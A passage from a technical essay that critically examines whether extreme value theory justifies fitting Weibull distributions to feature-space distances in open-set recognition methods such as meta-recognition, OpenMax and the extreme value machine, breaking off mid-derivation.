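# Do extreme value theory assumptions hold for distances in deep feature spaces?

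## Which distances are fitted, and what does extreme value theory say about them?

In open-set recognition, a system must name an input's class if that class was present in training and reject the input as unknown if it was not. An ordinary neural-network classifier does only the naming. It computes a score, called a logit, for each training class, and the softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one over the training classes. A network trained only on animals will therefore divide all its probability among animals when shown a car. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) separates the remedies into methods that change how the network learns and postprocessors, which compute a rejection score from a trained network's outputs.

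One family of postprocessors uses distances. At a late layer, a network represents each input image as a feature vector, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers. Images of one class tend to have feature vectors close together, so an input whose vector lies far from every known class is a candidate for rejection. Choosing a cutoff is difficult because a distance that is routine for a varied class may be very unusual for a uniform one. These methods fit a Weibull distribution to the most extreme distances in the training data and interpret the fitted curve as a probability. The stated reason for using a Weibull is extreme value theory (EVT), the branch of probability that describes the largest or smallest values of samples.

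Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015) make the strongest claim for extreme value theory in *The Extreme Value Machine*. They describe their curve's form as "statistically guaranteed to be the limiting distribution of relative proximity between data points", under what they call minor assumptions of continuity and smoothness. Such a guarantee would be useful because nobody has examples of the unknown classes to fit a curve to, and a theorem that fixed the curve's form in advance would partly make up for that.

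### The two limit theorems

Extreme value theory (EVT) does for largest and smallest values roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (Sagar et al., 2024) traces it to Leonard Tippett, who worked at the British Cotton Industry Research Association and noticed that a thread's strength is determined by its weakest fibre. Tippett and the statistician R. A. Fisher then derived the possible limiting distributions for such extremes.

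Take n independent draws from one distribution F and let Mₙ be the largest of them. As n grows, Mₙ moves towards the upper end of F, so its distribution either collapses onto a point or runs off to infinity unless one rescales it. Suppose that constants aₙ > 0 and bₙ exist for which

P((Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ ≤ z) → G(z) as n → ∞,

and that G is non-degenerate, meaning that it does not put all its probability on a single value. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, G must then be a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution:

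G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}, wherever 1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ > 0.

Here μ is the location, σ > 0 is the scale, and ξ is the shape parameter, which determines the type of limit. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet type, the limit for distributions whose upper tail decays as a power law. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp{−exp(−(z − μ)/σ)}, the Gumbel type, which is the limit for normal and exponential draws. A negative ξ gives the reversed Weibull type, which has a finite upper bound. For example, with uniform draws between 0 and 1, the probability that n(Mₙ − 1) is below a negative number z is (1 + z/n)ⁿ, which tends to eᶻ, the reversed Weibull with ξ = −1.

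The theorem restricts what the limit can be but does not guarantee that one exists. For instance, a variable with the smooth tail P(X > x) = 1/log x has such heavy extremes that no choice of aₙ and bₙ brings its maxima to a non-degenerate limit. The condition that a limit exists is usually expressed as membership of the domain of attraction of a type, which is the set of distributions whose rescaled maxima converge to that type. *Random Pareto front surfaces* (2024) states both of the theory's main theorems with this membership as the hypothesis.

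The other main theorem, named after Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, concerns every value above a high threshold instead of the single largest one. Such a value is an exceedance, and the amount by which it lies above the threshold u is its excess. If F belongs to the domain of attraction of a GEV distribution, then as u rises towards the upper endpoint of F the excesses come to follow a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

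P(X − u ≤ y given X > u) ≈ 1 − (1 + ξy/σᵤ)^(−1/ξ), for y > 0 and 1 + ξy/σᵤ > 0.

The shape ξ is the same as in the GEV formula, and the scale is σᵤ = σ + ξ(u − μ). At ξ = 0, the GPD is the exponential distribution. When ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than −σᵤ/ξ, so the variable's upper endpoint is u − σᵤ/ξ.

The theorems lead to different uses of the same data. A hydrologist with fifty years of daily rainfall data can keep the wettest day of each year and fit a GEV distribution to the fifty block maxima, or keep every day above a high threshold and fit a GPD to the excesses. Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, describe both approaches and note that they are equivalent in the limit, with parameters that determine one another. The distributions are still different, and a Weibull distribution is not a substitute for a GPD because the two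 families share only the exponential distribution.

### Weibull and reversed Weibull

Much of the literature uses the name "Weibull" for two distributions that are mirror images of each other. The ordinary Weibull distribution has the cumulative curve

P(Y ≤ y) = 1 − exp(−(y/λ)^κ), for y ≥ 0,

with shape κ and scale λ. It has a lower bound at zero and no upper bound, and it is a limit for minima. The weakest fibre in a thread is the standard sort of example. The reversed Weibull has an upper bound and no lower one, and it is a limit for maxima. To get from one to the other, change the sign: if Y is Weibull, then −Y has the cumulative curve exp(−(−z/λ)^κ) for z < 0, which is the GEV formula with ξ = −1/κ. The relation matters for reading papers, because κ is always positive while the corresponding ξ is always negative, and authors use the word "shape" for both.

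The largest and smallest values in a sample can have different types of limit, so a lower bound at zero does not determine the limit for the largest values. Sagar and colleagues illustrate this with exponential draws, whose maxima, after rescaling, converge to the Gumbel distribution and whose minima converge to the Weibull. The chance that all n draws exceed x is exp(−nx/a), where a is the mean of a single draw, so the smallest draw is itself exponential, which is a Weibull with κ = 1.

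A reversed Weibull curve reaches 1 at a finite distance, the largest the source can produce, while an ordinary Weibull curve approaches 1 without ever reaching it. The rescaled maxima of samples from an ordinary Weibull distribution converge to the Gumbel type, whatever the value of κ. An ordinary Weibull is therefore a reasonable, flexible curve to fit to the largest values in a sample, but it is not the distribution given by the limit theorem for bounded maxima.

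### Three fitting procedures

The practice began before deep features were in common use. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2010), in *Meta-Recognition*, wanted to predict, from the scores that a recognition system produced for a single input, whether its answer was right. Their systems included face and fingerprint matchers and an object recogniser. Each compares an input with a gallery of known classes and returns a similarity score for each comparison. At most one of those scores belongs to the true class, so nearly all of them are samples of what wrong matches look like. The procedure has four steps:

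1. Sort the scores and keep the k largest.
2. Set the top score aside, because it may be the true match and would distort the fit.
3. Fit a Weibull or GEV distribution to the remaining k − 1.
4. Check whether the top score is an outlier under that fit, at a confidence level δ. If it is, predict that the recognition succeeded.

Scheirer and colleagues often got good results with a very demanding confidence level, δ = 1 − 10⁻⁸. They justify the fit by imagining the gallery split into subsets, each of which contributes its best score, and they choose the Weibull because most scores are bounded on both sides. In a trial on two face-recognition algorithms with a tail of 75 scores, about 14.5% of the total, the Weibull gave clearly fewer wrong predictions than the more general GEV, and the reversed Weibull did about as well as the Weibull. The trial measured errors in predicting recognition success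 and failure, so it does not establish which distribution describes the tail.

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, carried the idea over to neural networks in a method called OpenMax. They changed what goes into the fit. Where meta-recognition uses the scores of one input against many classes, OpenMax uses many training images of one class. The vectors are the network's logits, one number per class, and Bendale and Boult call this list the activation vector. Their reasoning is that the whole pattern of scores is informative: a picture of a hammerhead shark should also raise the scores for other sharks and for whales, and leave those for birds and baseballs low. For each class, their Algorithm 1 runs as follows:

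1. Collect the activation vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Average them to get the class mean, the "mean activation vector".
3. Measure the distance from each of these vectors to the mean.
4. Pass the distances to a routine called FitHigh, which fits a Weibull distribution to the η largest.

The fit for each class gives a shift, a shape κ and a scale λ. For a new input, OpenMax measures the distance to the class mean and evaluates the Weibull cumulative curve at that distance. Bendale and Boult treat the result as the probability that the input is an outlier for that class, and OpenMax uses it to move part of the class's score to an added "unknown" class. They considered a plain distance cut-off but preferred to fit each class separately, because activation vectors are not uniform across classes and one shared threshold would not suit them all.

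FitHigh comes from LibMR, a library that the meta-recognition group wrote. According to its PyPI page, *LibMR, the MetaRecognition library*, it has one function for cases where larger values are better and another for cases where smaller values are better, and it handles the translation and flipping of the data because users find these hard to keep track of. Handling this automatically also hides from users the choice between a distribution for minima and one for maxima. OpenMax evaluates the ordinary Weibull curve on shifted distances.

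Bendale and Boult tested the method on AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 ImageNet classes and roughly 1,000 to 1,300 training images per class. They chose a tail size of η = 20 after trials on held-out data, so each Weibull fit uses the outermost twenty or so images of a class. The distance was a weighted mix of Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which depends on the angle between vectors but not their length. They fitted each of ten channels (crops of the image) separately, so the complete model contains 10,000 Weibull fits.

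The extreme value machine of Rudd and colleagues turns the question round. OpenMax fits a curve to the outskirts of a class, using that class's own images. The extreme value machine fits one to the place where the other classes begin, and it does so from the position of a single training point xᵢ:

1. Measure the distance from xᵢ to each training point xⱼ of a different class, and halve it: mᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖/2. The half-way mark is where a boundary between the two points would run.
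2. Keep the τ smallest half-distances.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which gives a shape κᵢ and a scale λᵢ.
4. For a new input x′, compute Ψ = exp(−(‖xᵢ − x′‖/λᵢ)^κᵢ), one minus the Weibull cumulative curve.

Rudd and colleagues call Ψ the probability of sample inclusion. It is close to 1 near xᵢ and falls towards zero around the distance at which points from other classes would set the boundary. A class's score for x′ is the largest Ψ among its points, and if no class's score reaches a chosen threshold, the machine rejects the input as unknown. Each training point has its own curve, so the first batch of their ImageNet experiment, which had 50 classes, needed 64,817 fits, one per point. Pruning then removed points whose neighbours already covered them, leaving 16,309.

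Step 3 rests on what Rudd and colleagues call the Margin Distribution Theorem. They change the sign of the half-distances, so that the smallest becomes the largest, and apply the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem to the maximum. Since a negated distance cannot exceed zero, they conclude that the limit is the reversed Weibull, the type with an upper bound. Changing the sign back gives an ordinary Weibull for the smallest half-distances. This uses the mirror image correctly, and here the bound at zero is at least on the side of the sample being fitted. However, the theorem requires more than continuity and smoothness. It assumes "sufficiently many" points from other classes, drawn from well-defined distributions, and a continuous, non-degenerate margin distribution. In the limit theorem stated before it, the printed formula also mistakenly takes the value z to infinity instead of the number of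 draws n. The older meta-recognition paper contains the same error, with x in place of z.

The tail sizes in this work vary widely. Rudd and colleagues chose the tail size, τ, by validation. On a data set of letters with 16 features per item, they chose τ = 75, or 0.5% of the 15,000 training points. On ImageNet, where they used 4,096-dimensional feature vectors from AlexNet and cosine similarity instead of Euclidean distance, they chose τ = 33,998, about half of the training points in the first batch.

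| Method | Values in the fit | Tail | Distribution | Name of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-recognition | Similarity scores of one input against many classes, without the top score | k largest | Weibull or GEV | Prediction of success or failure, at confidence δ |
| OpenMax | Distances from a class's correctly classified training images to the class mean | η largest | Weibull, after a shift | Probability that the input is an outlier for the class |
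| Extreme value machine | Half-distances from one training point to points of other classes | τ smallest | Weibull | Probability of sample inclusion, Ψ |

Only the extreme value machine fits the ordinary Weibull to a tail for which it is the limiting distribution. Of the two older methods, meta-recognition treats an outlier as evidence of a correct match, because the score is too high to come from a wrong one, while OpenMax treats it as a reason to reject the input.

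The OpenMax recipe is still used, including outside image recognition. Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, apply it to monitoring industrial plants, where an unknown class is a fault missing from the plant's records. They describe the same steps: average the correctly classified samples of a class, measure distances to that average, fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances, and use its cumulative distribution function as the "rejection probability". Their addition is to split each class into clusters first, since one fault can look different under different operating conditions, and to measure distances to the cluster centres.

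Two papers identify radio devices by small hardware flaws that show in their signals. *C²T-OpenMax* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fits the largest 5% of each device's distances, after dropping training samples for which the network gave the right device a probability of 0.8 or less. *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer* (2026) includes OpenMax as one of three benchmark methods. Some details of OpenMax have changed in later use. In the comparison by van den Bergh and colleagues, it works on features from the layer before the logits, with pure cosine distance. They also test a newer postprocessor, PostMax, whose designers switched to the GPD but fit it to each image's highest logit divided by the magnitude of its feature vector, not to a distance.

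### What the guarantee needs

Continuity and smoothness do not get from a list of distances to a Weibull probability, as the 1/log x tail already shows. For the theorems to justify these fits, all of the following have to be true, at least approximately:

- The fitted values are maxima or minima, each taken over many draws. If they are instead the k most extreme values of one sample, the theorem on exceedances applies and the limit is a GPD, which is the objection that Vignotto and Engelke raise against the extreme value machine.
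- A non-degenerate limit exists and is of the Weibull type. Scheirer and colleagues and Rudd and colleagues both infer the type from the fact that scores or distances have a bound.
- The draws are independent and come from one distribution. Distances that share a class mean or a reference point have something in common from the start, and the extreme value machine pools points from many different classes.
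- There are enough data, both for the limit to be a good approximation and for twenty or seventy-five values to pin down the parameters of a curve.
- The training distances represent the distances of new inputs from the same classes, even though the network learned from those very training images. Inputs from unknown classes come from other distributions, about which neither theorem gives any information.

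## Are the fitted distances maxima in the theorem's sense?

OpenMax takes one sample of distances per class and fits its curve to the largest of them. Only one of these is the sample's maximum. The others are exceedances, which enter the fit because they lie above a cut-off. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes how the maximum would vary if one drew the whole sample repeatedly, so estimating the maximum's distribution requires maxima from many samples or from many blocks of one sample.

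The example class in the code that Bendale and Boult released shows the numbers involved. It has 1,300 training images, of which the network classified 1,224 correctly, and the tail size is 20. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that all 1,300 distances count and that they are independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Twenty extreme values can come out of this sample in two ways:

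- Keep the 20 largest distances. Since P(X > x) = e^(−x), one draw in 65 exceeds ln 65 ≈ 4.17, so the 20 largest are the draws above roughly 4.17.
- Divide the distances at random into 20 blocks of 65 and keep the largest in each block. A block's maximum falls below ln 65 with probability (1 − 1/65)⁶⁵, or about 37%.

On average, about seven of the 20 largest distances are only the second or third largest in their block, so about seven of the 20 block maxima are not among the 20 largest distances.

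The two sets of values also follow different distributions. An exponential draw that exceeds a threshold does so by at least y with probability e^(−y), whatever the threshold, so the excesses over 4.17 (ln 65) are exponential with mean 1. Their density is greatest at the threshold. A block maximum minus ln 65 is at most z with probability (1 − e^(−z)/65)⁶⁵ ≈ exp(−e^(−z)), which is the Gumbel distribution, so the density of the block maxima peaks at ln 65 and falls on both sides. The 20 largest distances average about 5.15 and the block maxima about 4.76. The two distributions are close far into the tail, where 5.0% of the exceedances and 4.9% of the block maxima lie more than 3 above ln 65, but they differ near the threshold, where most of the fitted values lie.

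The extreme value machine has the same difficulty at the other end of the scale. Each training point has only one smallest half-distance, but Rudd and colleagues fit the curve to the τ smallest. Suppose that these are uniform between 0 and some cut-off u. Minima of uniform draws have a Weibull limit with κ = 1, so this is a case in which the theorem applies to the minimum. The maximum-likelihood equation for a Weibull shape is

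1/κ = E[X^κ ln X]/E[X^κ] − E[ln X],

and for uniform values it reduces to κ² = κ + 1, so a fit to a large tail gives κ ≈ 1.62 instead of 1. The scale is further off. It comes out at about 0.55u however many values are in the tail, while the nearest of 75 uniform values lies at about 0.013u on average. The fitted curve describes where a typical member of the tail lies, not where the nearest one does.

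### The portfolio argument

Scheirer and colleagues recognized this problem in their meta-recognition paper, warning that being in the tail "is not sufficient to make this an extreme value problem", because the top N values of any distribution still come from that distribution. This is correct for the theorem on maxima. However, they direct the warning at earlier work on target detection, which relied on the intuition that tails call for extreme value theory and used the GPD. They overlook the theorem on exceedances, under which a high enough tail is sufficient for the GPD, provided that the distribution belongs to a domain of attraction.

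To solve this, they imagine the gallery divided into independent subsets, which they call portfolios, a term from finance. They argue that the tail of the whole list of scores consists of the best scores from the best portfolios, so its members are maxima and the theorem applies to them. They assume that there are enough classes for the limit to be a good approximation, and that the portfolio samples are independent and identically distributed. They later relax the second assumption to exchangeability.

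The top scores need not be portfolio maxima. If one portfolio contains the scores 9 and 8 and another contains 3 and 2, the maxima are 9 and 3, but the top two scores are 9 and 8. One could make the top k scores of any sample maxima by putting each in a different portfolio after seeing the scores. But the division would then depend on the scores, so the maxima would no longer be independent draws from the distribution of a portfolio maximum.

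Smaller portfolios make it more likely that the largest distances are each the maximum of a different portfolio, but they fit the theorem less well, because it is about maxima of very many draws. If the 1,300 distances of the earlier example are split into 650 random pairs, the 20 largest all fall in different pairs about 86% of the time, but each is then the maximum of only two draws.

The argument would fail even if there were hundreds of large portfolios and their maxima followed a GEV distribution exactly. Scheirer and colleagues fit only the maxima above a high cut-off. These are again exceedances, this time within a sample of maxima, and their limiting distribution is a GPD with the same ξ.

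The tail sizes in the experiments make the portfolio interpretation even harder to accept. Scheirer and colleagues tried tails of up to 200 scores, 40% of the total, for an object recogniser, and used 25 scores, half of the total, for four image-retrieval methods. If 50 scores are split into 25 portfolios of two, the top 25 scores are the portfolio maxima only if every pair joins one score from the top half with one from the bottom half. A random pairing does this about once in 3.8 million tries. The theorem on exceedances offers little support either, because it needs a threshold near the upper endpoint, and a tail containing half of the scores has its threshold at the median. The same objection applies to the extreme value machine's ImageNet tail, which contains about half of the training points.

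The block-maximum theorem would be the right one for a face recogniser that stored fifty photographs of each person and reported only the best match per person. Every reported score would then be a maximum over fifty comparisons, and one would fit a GEV distribution to the scores of all the wrong people, not only to the highest ones.

The portfolio argument does not carry over from meta-recognition to OpenMax, which has no gallery to divide. Each OpenMax fit uses one class and one mean, and each distance compares a single training image with that mean, so it is not the best of several comparisons. One could split the class's images into arbitrary subsets, but that returns us to the 20 blocks of 65, where about a third of the fitted distances are not the largest in their block.

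### The generalized Pareto objection

Vignotto and Engelke object to the extreme value machine because a fit to the k most extreme values should rest on the GPD. Their objection applies equally to OpenMax, which fits the η largest distances. Rudd and colleagues mention the second theorem in a footnote as another kind of extreme value theorem, but derive their curve from the first.

Other researchers in open-set recognition had already chosen the GPD. *Sparse Representation-based Open Set Recognition* (2017) justifies this choice on the grounds that a GEV fit would require choosing one of the three types from prior knowledge, then cutting the data into segments and modelling the maximum of each. *C2AE* (2019), an open-set method built on an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct its input), also fits a GPD. It uses the mean excess function, E[W − u given W > u], to choose the threshold.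 For a GPD with ξ below 1, this function is a straight line in u, so one can look for the level above which the plotted averages become roughly straight. The survey by Sagar and colleagues lists three open-set methods that apply the GPD, all to reconstruction errors. The methods it lists that work on recognition scores use the Weibull or reversed Weibull.

The objection would be a quibble over names if Weibull curves were a kind of GPD. To see why the two families share only the exponential distribution, write y for the excess over the threshold. The probability that an excess is larger than y is

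- exp(−(y/λ)^κ) under the Weibull, and
- (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) under the GPD.

Now consider the hazard rate, which is the density at y divided by the probability of going beyond y. Two distributions of this kind are the same exactly when their hazard rates agree everywhere. The reciprocal of the hazard rate is

- (λ^κ/κ) · y^(1−κ) for the Weibull, and
- σ + ξy for the GPD.

As y shrinks to zero, the GPD expression tends to σ, a positive number. The Weibull expression tends to zero if κ is below 1 and to infinity if κ is above 1, so the two can agree only if κ = 1. In that case the Weibull expression is the constant λ, so ξ = 0 and σ = λ, and both distributions are exponential.

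The relation ξ = −1/κ between the Weibull for minima and the GEV formula does not apply here. It would pair κ = 1, where the Weibull is exponential, with ξ = −1, where the GPD is uniform.

When the distances have a positive, finite density at the threshold, the excesses have a positive, finite density at y = 0. A Weibull density at y = 0 is zero if κ is above 1 and infinite if κ is below 1. This disagreement occurs at every threshold, so raising the threshold does not remove it.

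Unlike the Weibull, the GPD can have a finite upper endpoint. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) fits a GPD to high cosine similarities from a frozen encoder and reports a shape of ξ = −0.39, which limits the excess to σ/0.39, or about 2.6σ. The fitted density reached zero at the upper limit of the scores, while the exponential alternative, a Weibull with κ = 1, assigned probability to similarities above that limit.

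### Where the Weibull curve starts

A two-parameter Weibull distribution starts at zero, but the largest distances in a class do not, so fitting one requires choosing where to place the edge of the tail on the Weibull's axis. In OpenMax, this choice is built into the fitting library, libMR, whose Weibull fitting Bendale and Boult call "slightly different" from that of MATLAB's standard function. The OpenMax implementation in pytorch-ood, a separate library of detectors for unusual inputs, also requires libMR, according to its documentation.

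libMR stores its shift of the data with the fitted parameters, so that a new distance undergoes the same shift before the program evaluates the curve. The project's page gives no figure for the shift. Some gap above zero is necessary if the program measures from the smallest distance in the tail, because that distance would otherwise become exactly zero and the Weibull likelihood would break down.

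The size of the gap matters a good deal. The values below come from fitting a Weibull by maximum likelihood to the tail above 4.17 in the exponential example, with the edge of the tail in three different places. They are for a very large tail, and estimates from 20 distances would scatter around them. The true probability of an excess above 5 is 0.7%.

| Where the edge of the tail goes | Fitted κ | Cumulative curve at the edge | Fitted probability of an excess above 5 |
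|---|---|---|---|
| At 0 (pure excesses) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| At 1 | 2.1 | 0.16 | 0.04% |
| At 4.17 (no shift) | 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.01% |

The same distances give a κ of 1.0, 2.1 or 4.5, so we can learn little about the tail from κ alone. Only the fit to pure excesses recovers the GPD, and it does so here because the example is exponential. In the other rows, the fitted curve puts at least a sixth of its probability below the edge, where the fit has no data, and falls off much too fast at large distances. A fixed gap such as 1 also makes the result depend on units. Multiplying every distance by ten would make the gap ten times smaller relative to the tail and change the fitted shape.

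With any of these shifts, the fit is a Weibull with a third parameter, its starting point, which the software fixes instead of estimating with κ and λ. This is a legitimate way to describe excesses, but it doesn't follow from either limit theorem.

### The Weibull as a convenient curve

One can defend the Weibull without the theorem, as a flexible curve. It has two parameters, includes the exponential as a special case, and can have a heavier or lighter tail than the exponential. Statisticians often choose a distribution because it fits and is easy to work with.

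*Bidding in Ancillary Service Markets* (2024), a study of electricity markets, does this openly. It describes a Weibull fit to the lowest tenth of data on flexible electricity capacity. The Weibull was chosen to make an analytical solution possible. The raw tail did not resemble a Weibull, so the data first had to be flipped and measured from the 10th percentile, which turns them into excesses. The fitted shape was 0.93, close to κ = 1, where the Weibull and the GPD coincide, so the choice between them can have made little difference.

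The defence holds fairly well even when κ is not 1. Uniform excesses, with ξ = −1, are hard for a Weibull to fit because they stop abruptly. Even so, the cumulative curve of the best-fitting Weibull, with κ ≈ 1.62, stays within about 8 percentage points of the true one. A sample of 20 is too small to reveal such an error. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and a given curve, needs a gap of about 29 points to reject at the 5% level with 20 values. A Weibull may serve as well as a GPD for ranking or describing distances inside the range of the training data.

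This defence, however, gives the Weibull the same standing as a gamma or lognormal curve, so its users have to check it against data. Rudd and colleagues' phrase "statistically guaranteed" no longer applies. The check is also weakest at large distances, where the curve is most needed. With twenty distances, users can test the fit near the edge of the tail but learn almost nothing about an excess of 5, where the fitted probabilities in the table differ by a factor of about 70. An input from an unknown class may lie that far out or farther, beyond every training image of the known class.

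## Does a bounded distance have to have a Weibull tail?

Even if the fitted distances were maxima, we would still need to establish which of the three extreme value types they converge to. Scheirer et al. and Rudd et al. both infer the Weibull type because their data are bounded and the other two types have no upper bound.

This step is invalid because the bound on the distances applies to Mₙ, while the limit describes the rescaled maximum (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ. If aₙ shrinks quickly enough as n grows, the endpoint of the data, rescaled in the same way, goes to infinity, and the limit has no upper bound. A finite endpoint is therefore necessary for a reversed Weibull limit but not sufficient.

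### A bounded variable with a Gumbel limit

Consider the distribution F(x) = 1 − exp(−x/(1 − x)) on 0 ≤ x < 1. One can produce it by drawing T from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and computing T/(1 + T), which squeezes the exponential's infinite range into the unit interval. The largest of n exponential draws is approximately ln n + G, where G is a Gumbel variable, so the largest of n draws from F is

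Mₙ ≈ 1 − 1/(1 + ln n + G).

With bₙ = 1 − 1/(1 + ln n) and aₙ = 1/(1 + ln n)², (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ tends to G, so the limit is Gumbel. The endpoint at 1 lies 1 + ln n rescaled units above bₙ. This gap is 7.9 units for a thousand draws and 14.8 for a million, and it grows without bound.

Fraga Alves and Neves (2013), in *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain*, give three families of such distributions. One has tails of the form exp(−(x* − x)^(−β)), where x* is the endpoint, and the example above is the case β = 1 apart from a constant factor. As a practical application, they mention athletics records, where an ultimate limit is plausible but the estimated ξ for several events is close to zero. *A general estimator for the right endpoint* (2014) extends their estimator to cover both ξ = 0 and ξ < 0 and applies it to records of supercentenarian women. It also adds a test for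 choosing between the Gumbel and Weibull domains, which is needed because a distribution with a finite endpoint can belong to either.

### The condition at the endpoint

Membership of the reversed Weibull domain depends on how the probability thins out just below x*. For some α > 0 and every c > 0, the distribution must satisfy

[1 − F(x* − ct)] / [1 − F(x* − t)] → c^α as t → 0.

This condition is regular variation at the endpoint, and it gives ξ = −1/α. The probability remaining above a point shrinks roughly as a power of the point's distance to x*, so each halving of that distance divides the probability by the same factor, 2^α. For a uniform distribution the factor is 2. In the example, 1 − F(1 − t) = e·exp(−1/t), and there is no fixed factor. Halving the distance from 0.1 to 0.05 divides the remaining probability by about 22,000, and halving it again divides the probability by nearly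 500 million.

Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, show what a proper derivation involves. They want to certify that a control system returns to rest from every starting point in some region. This requires a certain function to be negative throughout the region, so they sample the function and estimate its maximum. The function is continuous and the region is closed and bounded, so a finite maximum exists. They also assume a shape for the peak. Let the region have N dimensions, and let the function fall off near its one highest point like the q-th power of the distance from that point. The points whose values lie within z of the maximum then fill a patch with a width proportional to z^(1/q) and a volume proportional to z^(N/q). If the sampling density is positive and continuous there, the probability of landing in the patch is also proportional to z^(N/q).

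This is the power law the condition requires, with ξ = −q/N. The assumption excludes plateaus and flat directions, and the procedure issues a certificate only if the fitted ξ is negative. In the largest test system, with 500 dimensions, an ordinary quadratic peak would give ξ = −0.004, so even a correct derivation can give a tail very close to the Gumbel type.

Scheirer and colleagues name two bounded distributions that they think must lead to a Weibull, a truncated binomial and a truncated mixture of Gaussians. A binomial distribution puts positive probability on its largest value, so the maximum of enough draws almost always equals that value, and no rescaling gives a non-degenerate limit. The truncated Gaussian satisfies the condition because its density is positive and finite at the cut, which gives α = 1 and ξ = −1. But if the cut is 10 standard deviations above the mean, it takes about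 10²³ draws for the cut to visibly affect the maximum.

| Distribution | Upper endpoint | Limit for maxima | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 1 | Reversed Weibull | −1 |
| Standard normal, cut off at 10 | 10 | Reversed Weibull | −1 |
| Cosine of the angle between a fixed and a random direction in p dimensions | 1 | Reversed Weibull | −2/(p − 1) |
| 1 − exp(−x/(1 − x)) | 1 | Gumbel | 0 |
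| Normal, lognormal, gamma, chi | None | Gumbel | 0 |
| Ordinary Weibull, any κ | None | Gumbel | 0 |
| Student's t with ν degrees of freedom | None | Fréchet | 1/ν |
| Binomial | Largest count | No non-degenerate limit | – |
| P(X > x) = 1/ln x | None | No non-degenerate limit | – |

A finite sample can suggest the wrong limit, whether the true one is Gumbel or reversed Weibull. The reciprocal of the hazard rate is a straight line with slope ξ for a GPD, so for any other distribution its slope at a given level acts as an effective ξ there. For the example F, the slope is −2(1 − x), which tends to zero at the endpoint. But the slope is still −0.24 at the value that one draw in 1,300 exceeds, so a sample of 1,300 would appear to have a reversed Weibull limit. At the same level, the truncated normal has a slope of about −0.08 and looks nearly Gumbel, although its true ξ is −1.

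### Largest distances from a class mean

OpenMax fits the largest distances, so the lower bound at zero is not relevant to the tail it models. An upper bound probably exists, since pixel values have a fixed range and a network computes a continuous function of them. But nobody knows where it is, and there is no reason to think training images come near it.

As a simple model, suppose that the p coordinates of a feature vector vary independently around the class mean, each with a normal distribution of variance 1. The distance D to the mean then has a chi distribution with p degrees of freedom, and for large r, P(D > r) is approximately a constant times r^(p−2) exp(−r²/2). *Characterization of valid auxiliary functions for representations of extreme value distributions* (2023) lists tails of this form, a power of x times exp(−(bx)^τ), in the Gumbel domain. Unequal variances and correlations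 between the coordinates would change the constants and the power, but the limit would still be Gumbel. If whole vectors also differed in scale, and the scale had a power-law tail, the distances would have a Fréchet limit instead.

With p = 4,096, the size of AlexNet's late feature layers, the distances from the class mean average about 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Among 1,300 images, the twenty largest distances range from about 65.5 to 66.3, so the tail that OpenMax would fit spans little more than 1% of the distance.

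Cosine distance, which some later versions of OpenMax use, has an upper bound of 2, but this does little to justify assuming a Weibull tail. The cosine between a fixed and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/64, so its bounds at ±1 are 64 standard deviations from its mean. The extreme value limit is strictly a reversed Weibull with ξ ≈ −0.0005, but any sample one could collect would look normal.

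The terminology is also confusing, because statisticians use "Weibull-type" or "Weibull tail" for distributions where P(X > x) falls roughly like exp(−x^(1/θ)), with θ called the Weibull-tail coefficient. *Estimation of the Weibull tail-coefficient with linear combination of upper order statistics* (2011) gives θ = 1/2 for the normal distribution, 1 for the gamma and the logistic, and 1/κ for the ordinary Weibull. These distributions belong to the Gumbel domain. *On the penultimate tail behavior of Weibull-type models* (2011) describes them as a wide class within that domain, and *An entropic view of Pickands' theorem* (2008) treats them as its "Weibull subset".

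The ordinary Weibull shows why. Given that Y exceeds a threshold u, it exceeds u + y with probability

exp(−[(u + y)^κ − u^κ]/λ^κ).

When y is small compared with u, the bracket is close to κu^(κ−1)y, so the excess is approximately exponential with mean λ^κ u^(1−κ)/κ. As u rises, this mean becomes negligible compared with u and the approximation becomes exact, so the limiting excess distribution is exponential, which is the GPD with ξ = 0. The value of κ affects only how the mean excess changes with the threshold.

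Distances between Gaussian features thus have both a Weibull tail and a Gumbel limit. The Weibull tail does not justify the OpenMax curve, because the normal-like factor exp(−r²/2) resembles a Weibull with κ = 2 only at distances far beyond the data. A Weibull distribution with a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of 0.7 needs a κ of about 115.

### Smallest distances to other classes

The extreme value machine instead models the smallest distances, which are bounded below by zero, as the Weibull requires. Vignotto and Engelke derive the Weibull for this case. They apply the derivation to the distances from a new input to the training data, but it works equally well for the distances from a training point to points of other classes.

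Let the points of the other classes have a density f on a p-dimensional feature space, and let f be continuous and positive at the reference point x. A ball of radius δ around x has volume V_p δ^p, where V_p = π^(p/2)/Γ(p/2 + 1), and if δ is small the density hardly varies inside it. The distance D from x to a random point of another class then satisfies

P(D ≤ δ) ≈ f(x) V_p δ^p.

This is a power law at the endpoint with α = p, so the negated distance −D belongs to the reversed Weibull domain with ξ = −1/p. The Weibull curve also appears directly. The nearest of n independent points is farther away than δ with probability

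(1 − f(x) V_p δ^p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−n f(x) V_p δ^p),

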